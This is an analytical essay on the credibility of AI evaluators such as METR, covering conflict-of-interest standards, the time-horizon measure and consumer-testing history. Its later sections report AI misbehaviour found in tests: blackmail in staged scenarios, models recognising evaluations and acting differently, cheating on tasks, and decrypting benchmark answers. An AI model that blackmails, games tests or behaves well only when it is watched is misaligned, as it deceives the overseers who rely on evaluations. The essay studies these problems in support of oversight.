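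The August investigation of OpenAI's agents drew a more specific complaint. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer to the claim that the investigator was examining a spouse's organisation, but it leaves open whether he and OpenAI were already in talks. Christiano had previously worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

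Evaluators and labs also hire from each other. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. Ryan Greenblatt joined the August investigation from Redwood Research, and METR's website now lists him among its technical staff. Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, a lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017. Hedley later worked at a research centre and a philanthropic fund, both backed by effective altruist money, and now runs an evaluator called Guidelight.

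It is hard to know how a past job affects someone's judgement. A former employee may still have friends or shares at the company, but may also have left because of what happened there. Hedley publicly described OpenAI's president as preoccupied with raising money, which suggests little loyalty to the company. Bak-Coleman replies that individual intentions are not the point, because the public will look at the pattern. He may be right about the public's reaction, but whether a particular report's authors still own shares matters when judging that report, and evaluators can find this out and publish it.

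A future job is more worrying than a past one, because someone hoping for an offer has an obvious reason not to offend the company. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's own disclosures show that one of the people who worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR was right to tell readers, but it would have been better if someone else had done the work.

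The usual defence is that few people are qualified. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. This defence has some merit, because few people outside the labs have the experience to know that a model might recognise a test, or that a training method might hide a flaw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists such expertise as a requirement alongside independence.

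Scarcity explains the ties but does not make them harmless, and it excuses some less than others. METR may need to hire people who have worked at Anthropic, but it does not need to keep them on an assessment of Anthropic while they discuss returning to the company, or to share a building with lab staff.

Gyges's points about size and power are separate from the question of bias. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges exaggerates in joking that METR might not have enough relevant staff for a game of poker, since METR's website lists two dozen technical staff. But a small team that Anthropic can send home at any time will miss things. This is a reason to put less weight on the team's silence, or on a report that it found nothing wrong, but not to doubt a problem that it found and documented.

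### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum's standard for handling these ties, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to December 4, 2025. Section 2.2 requires that the developer under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a checklist breaks this into specific questions, such as one about shares that a spouse or dependant owns directly. The standard forbids control by the developer but requires only disclosure for most other ties.

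In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. He invents an evaluator called Andy, who co-founded the company he is now testing and gave his shares to his sister when he left. Andy's father invested in the company and also funds the evaluator through a charity. During the evaluation, Andy's sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

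He may be right about the checklist, but the standard also includes section 2.4. Read honestly, that section already covers Andy, who could hardly claim to have "clearly disclosed" his relevant conflicts while hiding the job offer. However, a general duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and specific questions exist because people are bad at that. Andy could also satisfy section 2.4 while keeping his conflicts, as long as he disclosed them.

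On the checklist, evaluators state whether any staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman points out that this misses people who have just left a company, finished consulting for it or received an offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. METR could truthfully answer "No" for the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic, though it disclosed those talks separately. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman says that the report's checklist does not mention his old job. Cunningham's case suggests that evaluators do sometimes disclose only what the form requires. This is Bak-Coleman's best point, and the checklist could cover these ties by adding a question about the past four years and any pending offers.

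Section 2.2 rules out control by the company under evaluation, but not by its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He reads the clause correctly, and this gap in it matters because a rival's money could push an evaluator towards harsh findings.

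The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) says that evaluators embedded in a lab should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which would include the lab's rivals. They should also have no other significant business with those companies and take no payment that depends on what they find. A minority stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire might still be allowed, depending on what "owned" means.

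**Family and friends.** The question about shares covers spouses, partners and dependants, but not siblings (such as Andy's sister), friends or former colleagues. The rule needs some limit, because few people could list all their friends' investments. But so many people in the field know one another that the rule leaves out many of the ties critics complain about most.

**Future access.** Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear that a lab will not invite it back after a harsh report. He is right, but a better conflict-of-interest form would not help, because the fear comes from the lab's power to choose its evaluators.

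He also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR lists its supporters, but a reader has to know who invested in Anthropic in 2021 to see why Schmidt Sciences or the Survival and Flourishing Fund might matter. Evaluators could ask their largest donors about such investments and publish the answers.

Bak-Coleman exaggerates when he says that the standard makes clearly captured evaluations look independent. His examples show ties, and sometimes poor disclosure, but he does not identify a finding that was wrong because of them. Still, the changes he implies would be easy to make, and an evaluator with nothing to hide would lose little by adopting them.

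### Shared beliefs and the charge of effective altruism

METR and Apollo Research exist because their founders were worried about AI. METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world needs early warnings. Apollo says its goal is to prevent AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks. People who find these ideas absurd are unlikely to apply for jobs at either organization.

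Critics often describe these ties in terms of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many people in the movement have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of both. Curi reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR for their ties to the movement. METR's supporters include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both grew out of the movement. In Washington, calling someone an effective altruist is also a political accusation, because the movement's concerns about AI often lead to calls for regulation that parts of the Trump administration oppose.

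The label is a weak objection to a particular finding because it doesn't identify an error. Someone can share a movement's worries and still count correctly how many steps of an attack a model completed. But a shared outlook can affect results in less obvious ways. Cancer researchers also choose their field out of concern, but the existence of cancer isn't in dispute, whereas the danger of losing control of AI is part of what METR is trying to establish.

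Evaluators' beliefs probably matter most when they choose which questions to study. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities, or how much their answers vary with the wording of a request. A bank or hospital would care about these ordinary problems. An evaluator that assigns its limited staff to study loss of control will learn less about them, even if it is honest.

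Belief also has more influence where the evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of the evidence it saw in its November assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so safety standards cannot rest on judgements that outsiders are unable to inspect. This is a good reason to discount an evaluator's overall opinion about risk more heavily than its measurements.

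When evaluators share an outlook, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all be making the same mistake. The Forum's letter calls for embedding several organisations with different viewpoints and letting them publish their disagreements.

Evaluators from outside the effective altruism movement have ties too. Booz Allen sells AI evaluations to clients, so it benefits when people think existing ones are inadequate. Elon Musk has suggested that labs in the United States and China review each other's models, which would put competitors in charge of the results. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies announced a business partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. METR would pass the Forum's rule against other significant business, but Accenture probably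 would not.

### Too lenient, or too alarmist?

Gyges and Bak-Coleman worry that evaluators will go easy on the labs. Critics who call the findings marketing, or blame effective altruism, usually suspect evaluators of exaggerating the danger, which would leave different evidence than leniency would.

METR's record on Anthropic does not look much like that of an evaluator going easy on the company. Such an evaluator would tend to endorse Anthropic's conclusions and drop criticisms between the draft and the published version, and other people would later reveal problems it had known about. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It said that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample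 was too small. Five months later Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access, so the criticism evidently had not led the company to stop working with METR.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments did not change any of METR's conclusions.

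An evaluator that exaggerated danger would also issue warnings that proved too severe more often than too mild, read ambiguous results in the alarming direction, and seldom publish results that made AI look weak. METR has published at least one prominent result that made AI look weak. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, although they believed the tools had made them faster. An organisation that only wanted AI to look powerful would have had little reason to run that trial, let alone publicise it. The trial was not about catastrophic risk, however, so it is weaker evidence of how METR handles the subject it cares about most.

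In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who suspect METR of either leniency or alarmism can find support in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

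The two suspicions are compatible. An evaluator whose staff fear AI and have friends at Anthropic might overstate the danger of AI in general while being too lenient about how Anthropic handles it. That would help a company that markets itself as the responsible developer of a frightening technology. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports counts against this, but it doesn't show whether METR would have been harsher about another lab with the same evidence. To find out, someone would have to compare METR's reviews of several labs by the same criteria, or have an evaluator with different ties examine the same material from Anthropic and publish any disagreements with METR.

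## Weak tests and results that are read too broadly

Some findings deserve to be discounted no matter who publishes them, because the test is weak or because people read too much into a valid score. The evaluator's own description of the test often contains evidence of these problems.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, reviewed 445 benchmarks. The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 by searching for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and then to 522 by screening them with an AI model, GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept those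 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models scored on it.

The experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the ability it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' conclusions. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and a model gets credit only if its answer exactly matches the correct one.

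Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model answers 74 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 70, the margin of error on the four-point gap is about 12 points, so the second model could easily score higher on another 100 questions. Small tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. AISI's three successes in ten attempts with Mythos are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

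Bean and colleagues focused mainly on construct validity, which means whether a test measures what its name claims. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Even an accurate score doesn't support the claim that the model has a doctor's expertise, because answering exam questions is a small part of what doctors do. In the review, 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

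The institute's press release goes a little further than the review, saying that around half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. Bean and colleagues report that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and that the experts rated 47.8% of those definitions as contested. A paper can clearly define "harmlessness" even if other researchers define it differently. The percentages are approximate, because the experts agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper.

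The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, so it can't show whether a particular test by METR or AISI is any good. METR publishes confidence intervals with its time horizons, so a critic who cites the 16% figure against METR is blaming it for other people's omission.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, using 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files was a particular kind of program. One of the longer tasks, making a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, took people about eight hours.

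METR hired skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. For most tasks it took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary one. For 21 tasks it had no usable timings, so researchers estimated the length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

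probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so h is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%.

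OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR also calculated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which was four to six times shorter. If it was five times shorter for o3, the curve predicts 80% success on tasks of 22 minutes, 36% on tasks of 3 hours 40 minutes, and 12% on tasks of about 18 hours.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted each model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

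### Objections to the measure

The curve needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and METR ran short of hard ones. After enlarging the collection in January 2026, METR (2026) reported that the best models could do almost everything in the new version too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the collection had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR had more often guessed how long the long ones would take a person. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

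Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They noted that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human completion time and used an expert's figure instead. They also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian proposed a better-fitting curve but did not challenge the exponential trend.

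METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to take into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A task that someone gives up on after four hours probably takes longer than that, and including such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's choice therefore makes the models look weaker, which one would not expect from an organisation trying to exaggerate their power.

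Other features of the test make models look stronger. The tasks are tidier than most real work, as Transformer complained. Kwa and colleagues had already scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. So tidiness affects the level of the time horizon more than its growth, at least within METR's collection.

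The people METR timed had also never seen the code before. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models' results matched the contractors' times. A job that METR would count as two hours might take an experienced employee between 7 and 24 minutes, but a manager who hears "two hours" will probably think of two hours of that employee's work.

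### What the time horizon still supports

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that many people overstated the precision of its time horizon measure or drew conclusions it did not support. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish much faster, so it does not show how long an AI system can work alone. It does not mean that a company can hand over every job shorter than the horizon, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. The horizon also varies widely between fields, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

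Kwa still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, though not by the exact horizon of any one model. He also stood by the forecast that, if the trend continued, AI would reach tasks that take a working month (167 hours) in about 2030.

He has good reason to trust the trend more than the individual figures. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly twelve doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of all the long tasks by a factor of two, there would have been nearly eleven, and the doubling time would be only about 9% longer. ErnestScribbler's calculations gave a similar result. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors matter more over a single year, when the horizon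 may double only two or three times. Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of its longer tasks had no human timings.

By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. That month's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

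The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. However, the staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

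*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam got the forecast figures by converting scores on a different index into METR's hours, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's results on messy tasks and with its 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The chart is decent evidence that AI is improving quickly at checkable software work, but it doesn't reliably show how much of a programmer's job AI can do.

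### Staged scenarios

Many tests of whether a model tends to misbehave rely on an invented situation, such as the fictional company in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments. One case of blackmail there shows that the model's training did not rule blackmail out, and it gives the lab a specific failure to work on. Running the same scenario on several models can also show which ones misbehave more readily under that kind of pressure.

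The experiments cannot show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. That also depends on how often a model would end up in such a situation, and the researchers put it there on purpose. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in half of the runs. That result would be the same however rare the scenario was in real use. But a billion real conversations would produce about 500 cases of blackmail if one in a million resembled the scenario, and probably one or none if only one in a billion did.

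People who call the scenario contrived are right that its percentages are not a forecast, and readers are right to discount a headline that presents them as one. The behaviour was still real, because the researchers contrived only the situation and not the model's response to it.

Staged tests may even make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents react to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. They published the study on OpenAI's research blog, and a lab benefits from evidence that its products behave better in real use. However, they called the result unexpected, and outside testers could check it if OpenAI shared enough data on real use.

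### When models recognise a test

Some of the difference between tests and real use may arise because models notice they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how AISI looked for this in two Anthropic models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Yet the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions could therefore conclude that the problem was disappearing when it was getting worse.

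Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, it told them apart more than 70% of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore represent the difference internally, but this doesn't show that they act on it. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

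A model can also spoil a test of ability by recognizing it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer in those cases was evidence of considerable skill, but not of skill at finding obscure facts on the web, which BrowseComp is supposed to measure.

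For safety tests, the important question is whether recognising a test changes what the model does, and the evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that was easy to cheat on. Adding a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Hsu and Arnesen found that merely telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Naming the right purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong one shifted them substantially in the other. The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also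 hinted at the test's purpose.

Labs do not always publish what readers would need to correct for the effect of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to affect a choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic's system card gave little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

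If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, a reassuring result is much weaker evidence than it seems. Misbehaviour is harder to interpret. A model that cheats even though it suspects a test might cheat more when it has no such suspicion, but a model that thinks the scenario is fictional might do things it would never do to a real person. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by running the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and publishing the rate of misbehaviour for each version.

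### Telling an objection from a dismissal

Critics of a test often sound like people who have simply decided not to believe it. One way to tell them apart is to ask what evidence would change their minds. ErnestScribbler still worries that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and asks METR for the data that would settle it. cheema wants an estimate of how test awareness alters a model's behaviour, which Anthropic could supply. Naam calls METR's staff honest and competent and bases his case on figures from inside the labs, so better figures could prove him wrong.

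Someone who thinks METR's tasks are too artificial can reasonably say that no score on them would be convincing, as long as they can describe a test that would be. METR's November update partly met such critics' requests, and the models did badly on its new judgement tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, called the change welcome, according to Newsroom America. A critic who dismisses METR's high scores as hype and its low scores as a show of modesty to win trust leaves no result that could count as evidence.

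People who rely on METR's chart should be able to answer the same question. Naam says the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. If that continued for another year, it would be a good reason to stop using the chart to forecast what AI will do at work.

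## How consumer testing organisations earned trust

METR and AISI have tested AI models for only a few years, so readers have little record to judge them by. Consumer testing organisations, which test products such as soap, cars and chocolate, have a record going back to the late 1920s. Companies, politicians and rival testers have accused them of bias, incompetence and hidden politics, and some of the accusations had merit.

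### Consumers' Research and the 1935 strike

Frederick Schlink's Consumers' Club, the first American organisation to rate products for consumers, published its ratings before it had tested anything. Schlink, an engineer who had worked at the National Bureau of Standards, wrote *Your Money's Worth* with Stuart Chase in 1927, attacking misleading advertising and shoddy goods. *Buyer Beware* (Williams, 1995) describes how the club followed the book that October with a list of products in two columns. Ivory soap was in the recommended column and Lifebuoy in the other.

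The club became Consumers' Research in 1929, with a little over 5,000 subscribers, and by 1935 it had more than 50,000. Some of this growth came from *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* (1932), in which Schlink and his colleague Arthur Kallet accused companies of using the public as test animals for unsafe food, drugs and cosmetics. The book sold about 250,000 copies, and subscriptions rose at once. The new subscribers were probably responding more to the book's horror stories than to a record of accurate tests. Outside laboratories and consultants did the organisation's early testing, and it had room for its own laboratory only after it moved to rural New Jersey in 1933.

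In September 1935 the staff went on strike, after a summer of failed negotiations and the dismissal of three employees and a board member. Schlink believed that communists were trying to take over and would not compromise. The strike failed, and Kallet and several others left. A group led by Colston Warne, an economist at Amherst College, founded Consumers Union in February 1936 (Duke University Libraries, *Early History*). Its first magazine came out that May. It covered breakfast cereals, stockings, lead in toys and credit unions (Duke Today, 2019). The magazine later became Consumer Reports, and the organisation took the same name in 2012.

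Readers accepted the motives of the two testing organisations before either could afford much equipment. By the autumn of 1938 each had about 60,000 members, and Time magazine's column *The Press* reported that nobody had successfully questioned the honesty of either one. It also reported that manufacturers often scorned their research. Some companies spent millions on their own laboratories and reckoned that neither tester could take in more than $200,000 a year. The testers replied that universities and private laboratories did much of their testing free, and that the government did some of it cheaply.

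### Rules against favouring a manufacturer

Consumers Union bought the products it tested instead of accepting them from manufacturers. EBSCO's *Consumers Union of the United States* credits this practice with helping to keep the organisation believable. A tester who shops anonymously gets the same product as any customer, so the manufacturer cannot pick out its best unit or build one specially for the test. AI evaluators often cannot do this, because the models they most need to examine are not yet on sale.

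The magazine also carried no advertising, so no company could punish a bad review by cancelling its advertisements. *Time* reported in about 1970 that nearly all of the organisation's $10 million annual budget came from sales of the magazine and occasional books. Freedom from advertisers probably mattered most on tobacco. In 1938 Consumers Union called cigarettes "deleterious to the human machine", and in 1953 it judged the link between habitual smoking and lung cancer "very suggestive". Duke University Libraries' *Controversies* notes that the 1953 judgement came four years before the US Surgeon General declared smoking a health hazard. A magazine that depended on cigarette advertising would have lost revenue by publishing those articles. The early warnings also proved right, which gave readers who remembered them a better reason to trust the magazine than its funding did.

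For decades Consumers Union also refused to let companies use its ratings in their advertisements. This rule is the most direct answer to the charge that a test is marketing. A good rating could still raise a product's sales, but Consumers Union earned nothing from the increase.

All three rules protect readers from a tester that goes easy on companies, but not from one that exaggerates a danger to sell magazines. *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* had shown how well warnings of danger could sell. A donation-funded AI evaluator is in a similar position. METR's refusal of company money is a good answer to people who think it flatters the labs, but it doesn't address the suspicion that it exaggerates danger to attract donations.

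### The Good Housekeeping seal

A tester can also become famous while taking money from the companies it tests. *The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval* (Strach and Russell, 2003) traces how the women's magazine Good Housekeeping began testing household goods in 1902, charging manufacturers a fee. Soon it accepted advertisements only for products that had passed, and it promised refunds to dissatisfied readers. From 1909, a product that passed could carry the magazine's Seal of Approval on its packaging, even if its maker never bought an advertisement.

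In its first year of testing products, Good Housekeeping reportedly turned down $196,000 of the $240,000 in advertising that companies offered. Harvey Wiley, a former government chemist famous for his fight against adulterated food, joined the magazine in 1912 for less than he could have earned elsewhere. He later said that he had rejected more than a million dollars' worth of advertising. These figures come from the magazine's own people, but if they are right, it gave up a great deal of revenue to maintain its standards.

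By the 1930s Good Housekeeping's standards had slipped. In August 1939 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had just gained new powers over deceptive advertising, filed a complaint against Hearst, the magazine's publisher. Products advertised in the magazine included a vitamin preparation that supposedly nourished the skin by feeding the capillaries, and a medicine said to destroy the "pimple germ" in sixty seconds. The magazine had also offered readers a "free" shopping service while collecting a commission of 5% or more on what they bought.

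The FTC's case against Good Housekeeping took 21 months and produced more than 8,000 pages of testimony. The FTC concluded that the magazine's seal had covered only a product's construction and chemical composition, while readers believed that the product would do what the advertisement said. In May 1941 it ordered the magazine to state the limits of its guarantee clearly. Many of those involved had something to gain. The publisher of The Ladies' Home Journal and the editor of McCall's testified against their competitor, although both their magazines had advertised some of the same products. Time reported that a Hearst manager blamed subversive groups that wanted to destroy advertising. Consumers Union, a rival tester, thought the order far too mild and headlined its account "Crime Without Punishment". These interests don't affect the FTC's main point, because anyone could compare what the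 magazine tested with what its readers thought it had tested.

After the government's case, the magazine dropped the words "tested and approved" from the seal and promised a refund or replacement instead. It also began letting advertisers print the seal in their advertisements and stopped awarding it to products that did not advertise in the magazine, which tied the seal more closely to advertising.

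Good Housekeeping changed the wording of its seal only after a government order, but readers hardly seemed to mind. The magazine's circulation reached 2.5 million in 1943 and passed 3.5 million by the mid-1950s. In a 1975 study in Delaware, 98% of consumers recognised the seal, a higher share than for any other mark, including that of the safety certifier Underwriters' Laboratories. Yet Strach and Russell cite research suggesting that people still believed the seal promised more than it did. Recognition is therefore poor evidence that a tester deserves trust. People who took METR's early pilots for audits also read too much into them, but METR published a correction without being ordered to.

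### The communist charge

Critics who dismiss METR for its connections with effective altruism are making the kind of argument that Consumers Union faced for almost twenty years. Consumers Union did have political sympathies. It had a Labor Advisory Board of prominent trade unionists, and it reported on the conditions of the workers who made the products it rated.

Former colleagues of Consumers Union's staff accused it of being a communist front. According to Williams, Consumers' Research was involved in nearly every such attack. It supplied the material for a 1939 report that J. B. Matthews, an associate of Schlink's, wrote for the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists. In 1944 the committee put Consumers Union on its list of subversive organisations.

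After representatives of the Better Business Bureaus drew attention to the listing in 1951, Ohio schools briefly banned Consumer Reports from classrooms, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Nothing Could Have Astonished Me More*. The next year, a woman from an "Americanism Committee" complained about the magazine to Lynn Blaylock, a librarian in Bryan, Texas, who asked the American Library Association for advice. The association's committee on intellectual freedom had looked into the accusation and found the case "at best, tenuous and without evidence of subversion". It declined to endorse the magazine, but told librarians to resist people who wanted to stop Americans from being informed.

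Consumers Union got itself removed from the list in 1954, after years of legal protests. Two years later, a high school librarian in Kansas was still asking whether her school could safely subscribe to its magazine.

The librarians handled the charge well because they asked what the evidence was instead of arguing about who deserved trust. Consumers Union also benefited from having no advertisers for its enemies to frighten away. The accusation had little to do with most of its ratings. A reader who suspected Consumers Union of favouring trade unions had good reason to be careful with its reports on factory conditions, but much less reason to doubt its shampoo ratings, which the reader could check by buying a bottle. People who doubt an AI evaluator's politics can sometimes check a result by running a released model themselves, but not when the finding concerns a model nobody else has seen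 or a disaster that has not happened.

### Bose and Suzuki in court

In May 1970 Consumer Reports reviewed a new Bose loudspeaker system and wrote that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued after the magazine refused to print a retraction. The trial judge decided that one statement was false and that the magazine had either known this or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc.* records damages of $115,296, which the First Circuit overturned. Goodale explains that the appeals judges thought "along the wall" would have been more precise, but did not accept that imprecise wording proved the magazine had lied.

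The US Supreme Court agreed in 1984. It ruled that appeals courts must examine the evidence of "actual malice" for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc. (1984)*. Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is. The decision gave product testers valuable protection, but readers can learn little about the loudspeakers from it, because a tester can win such a case by showing that it made an honest mistake.

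The Suzuki case raised harder questions about how Consumers Union ran its tests. In 1988 its magazine, Consumer Reports, rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it rolled over too easily. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the rating again in its sixtieth anniversary issue, and accused Consumers Union of rigging the test.

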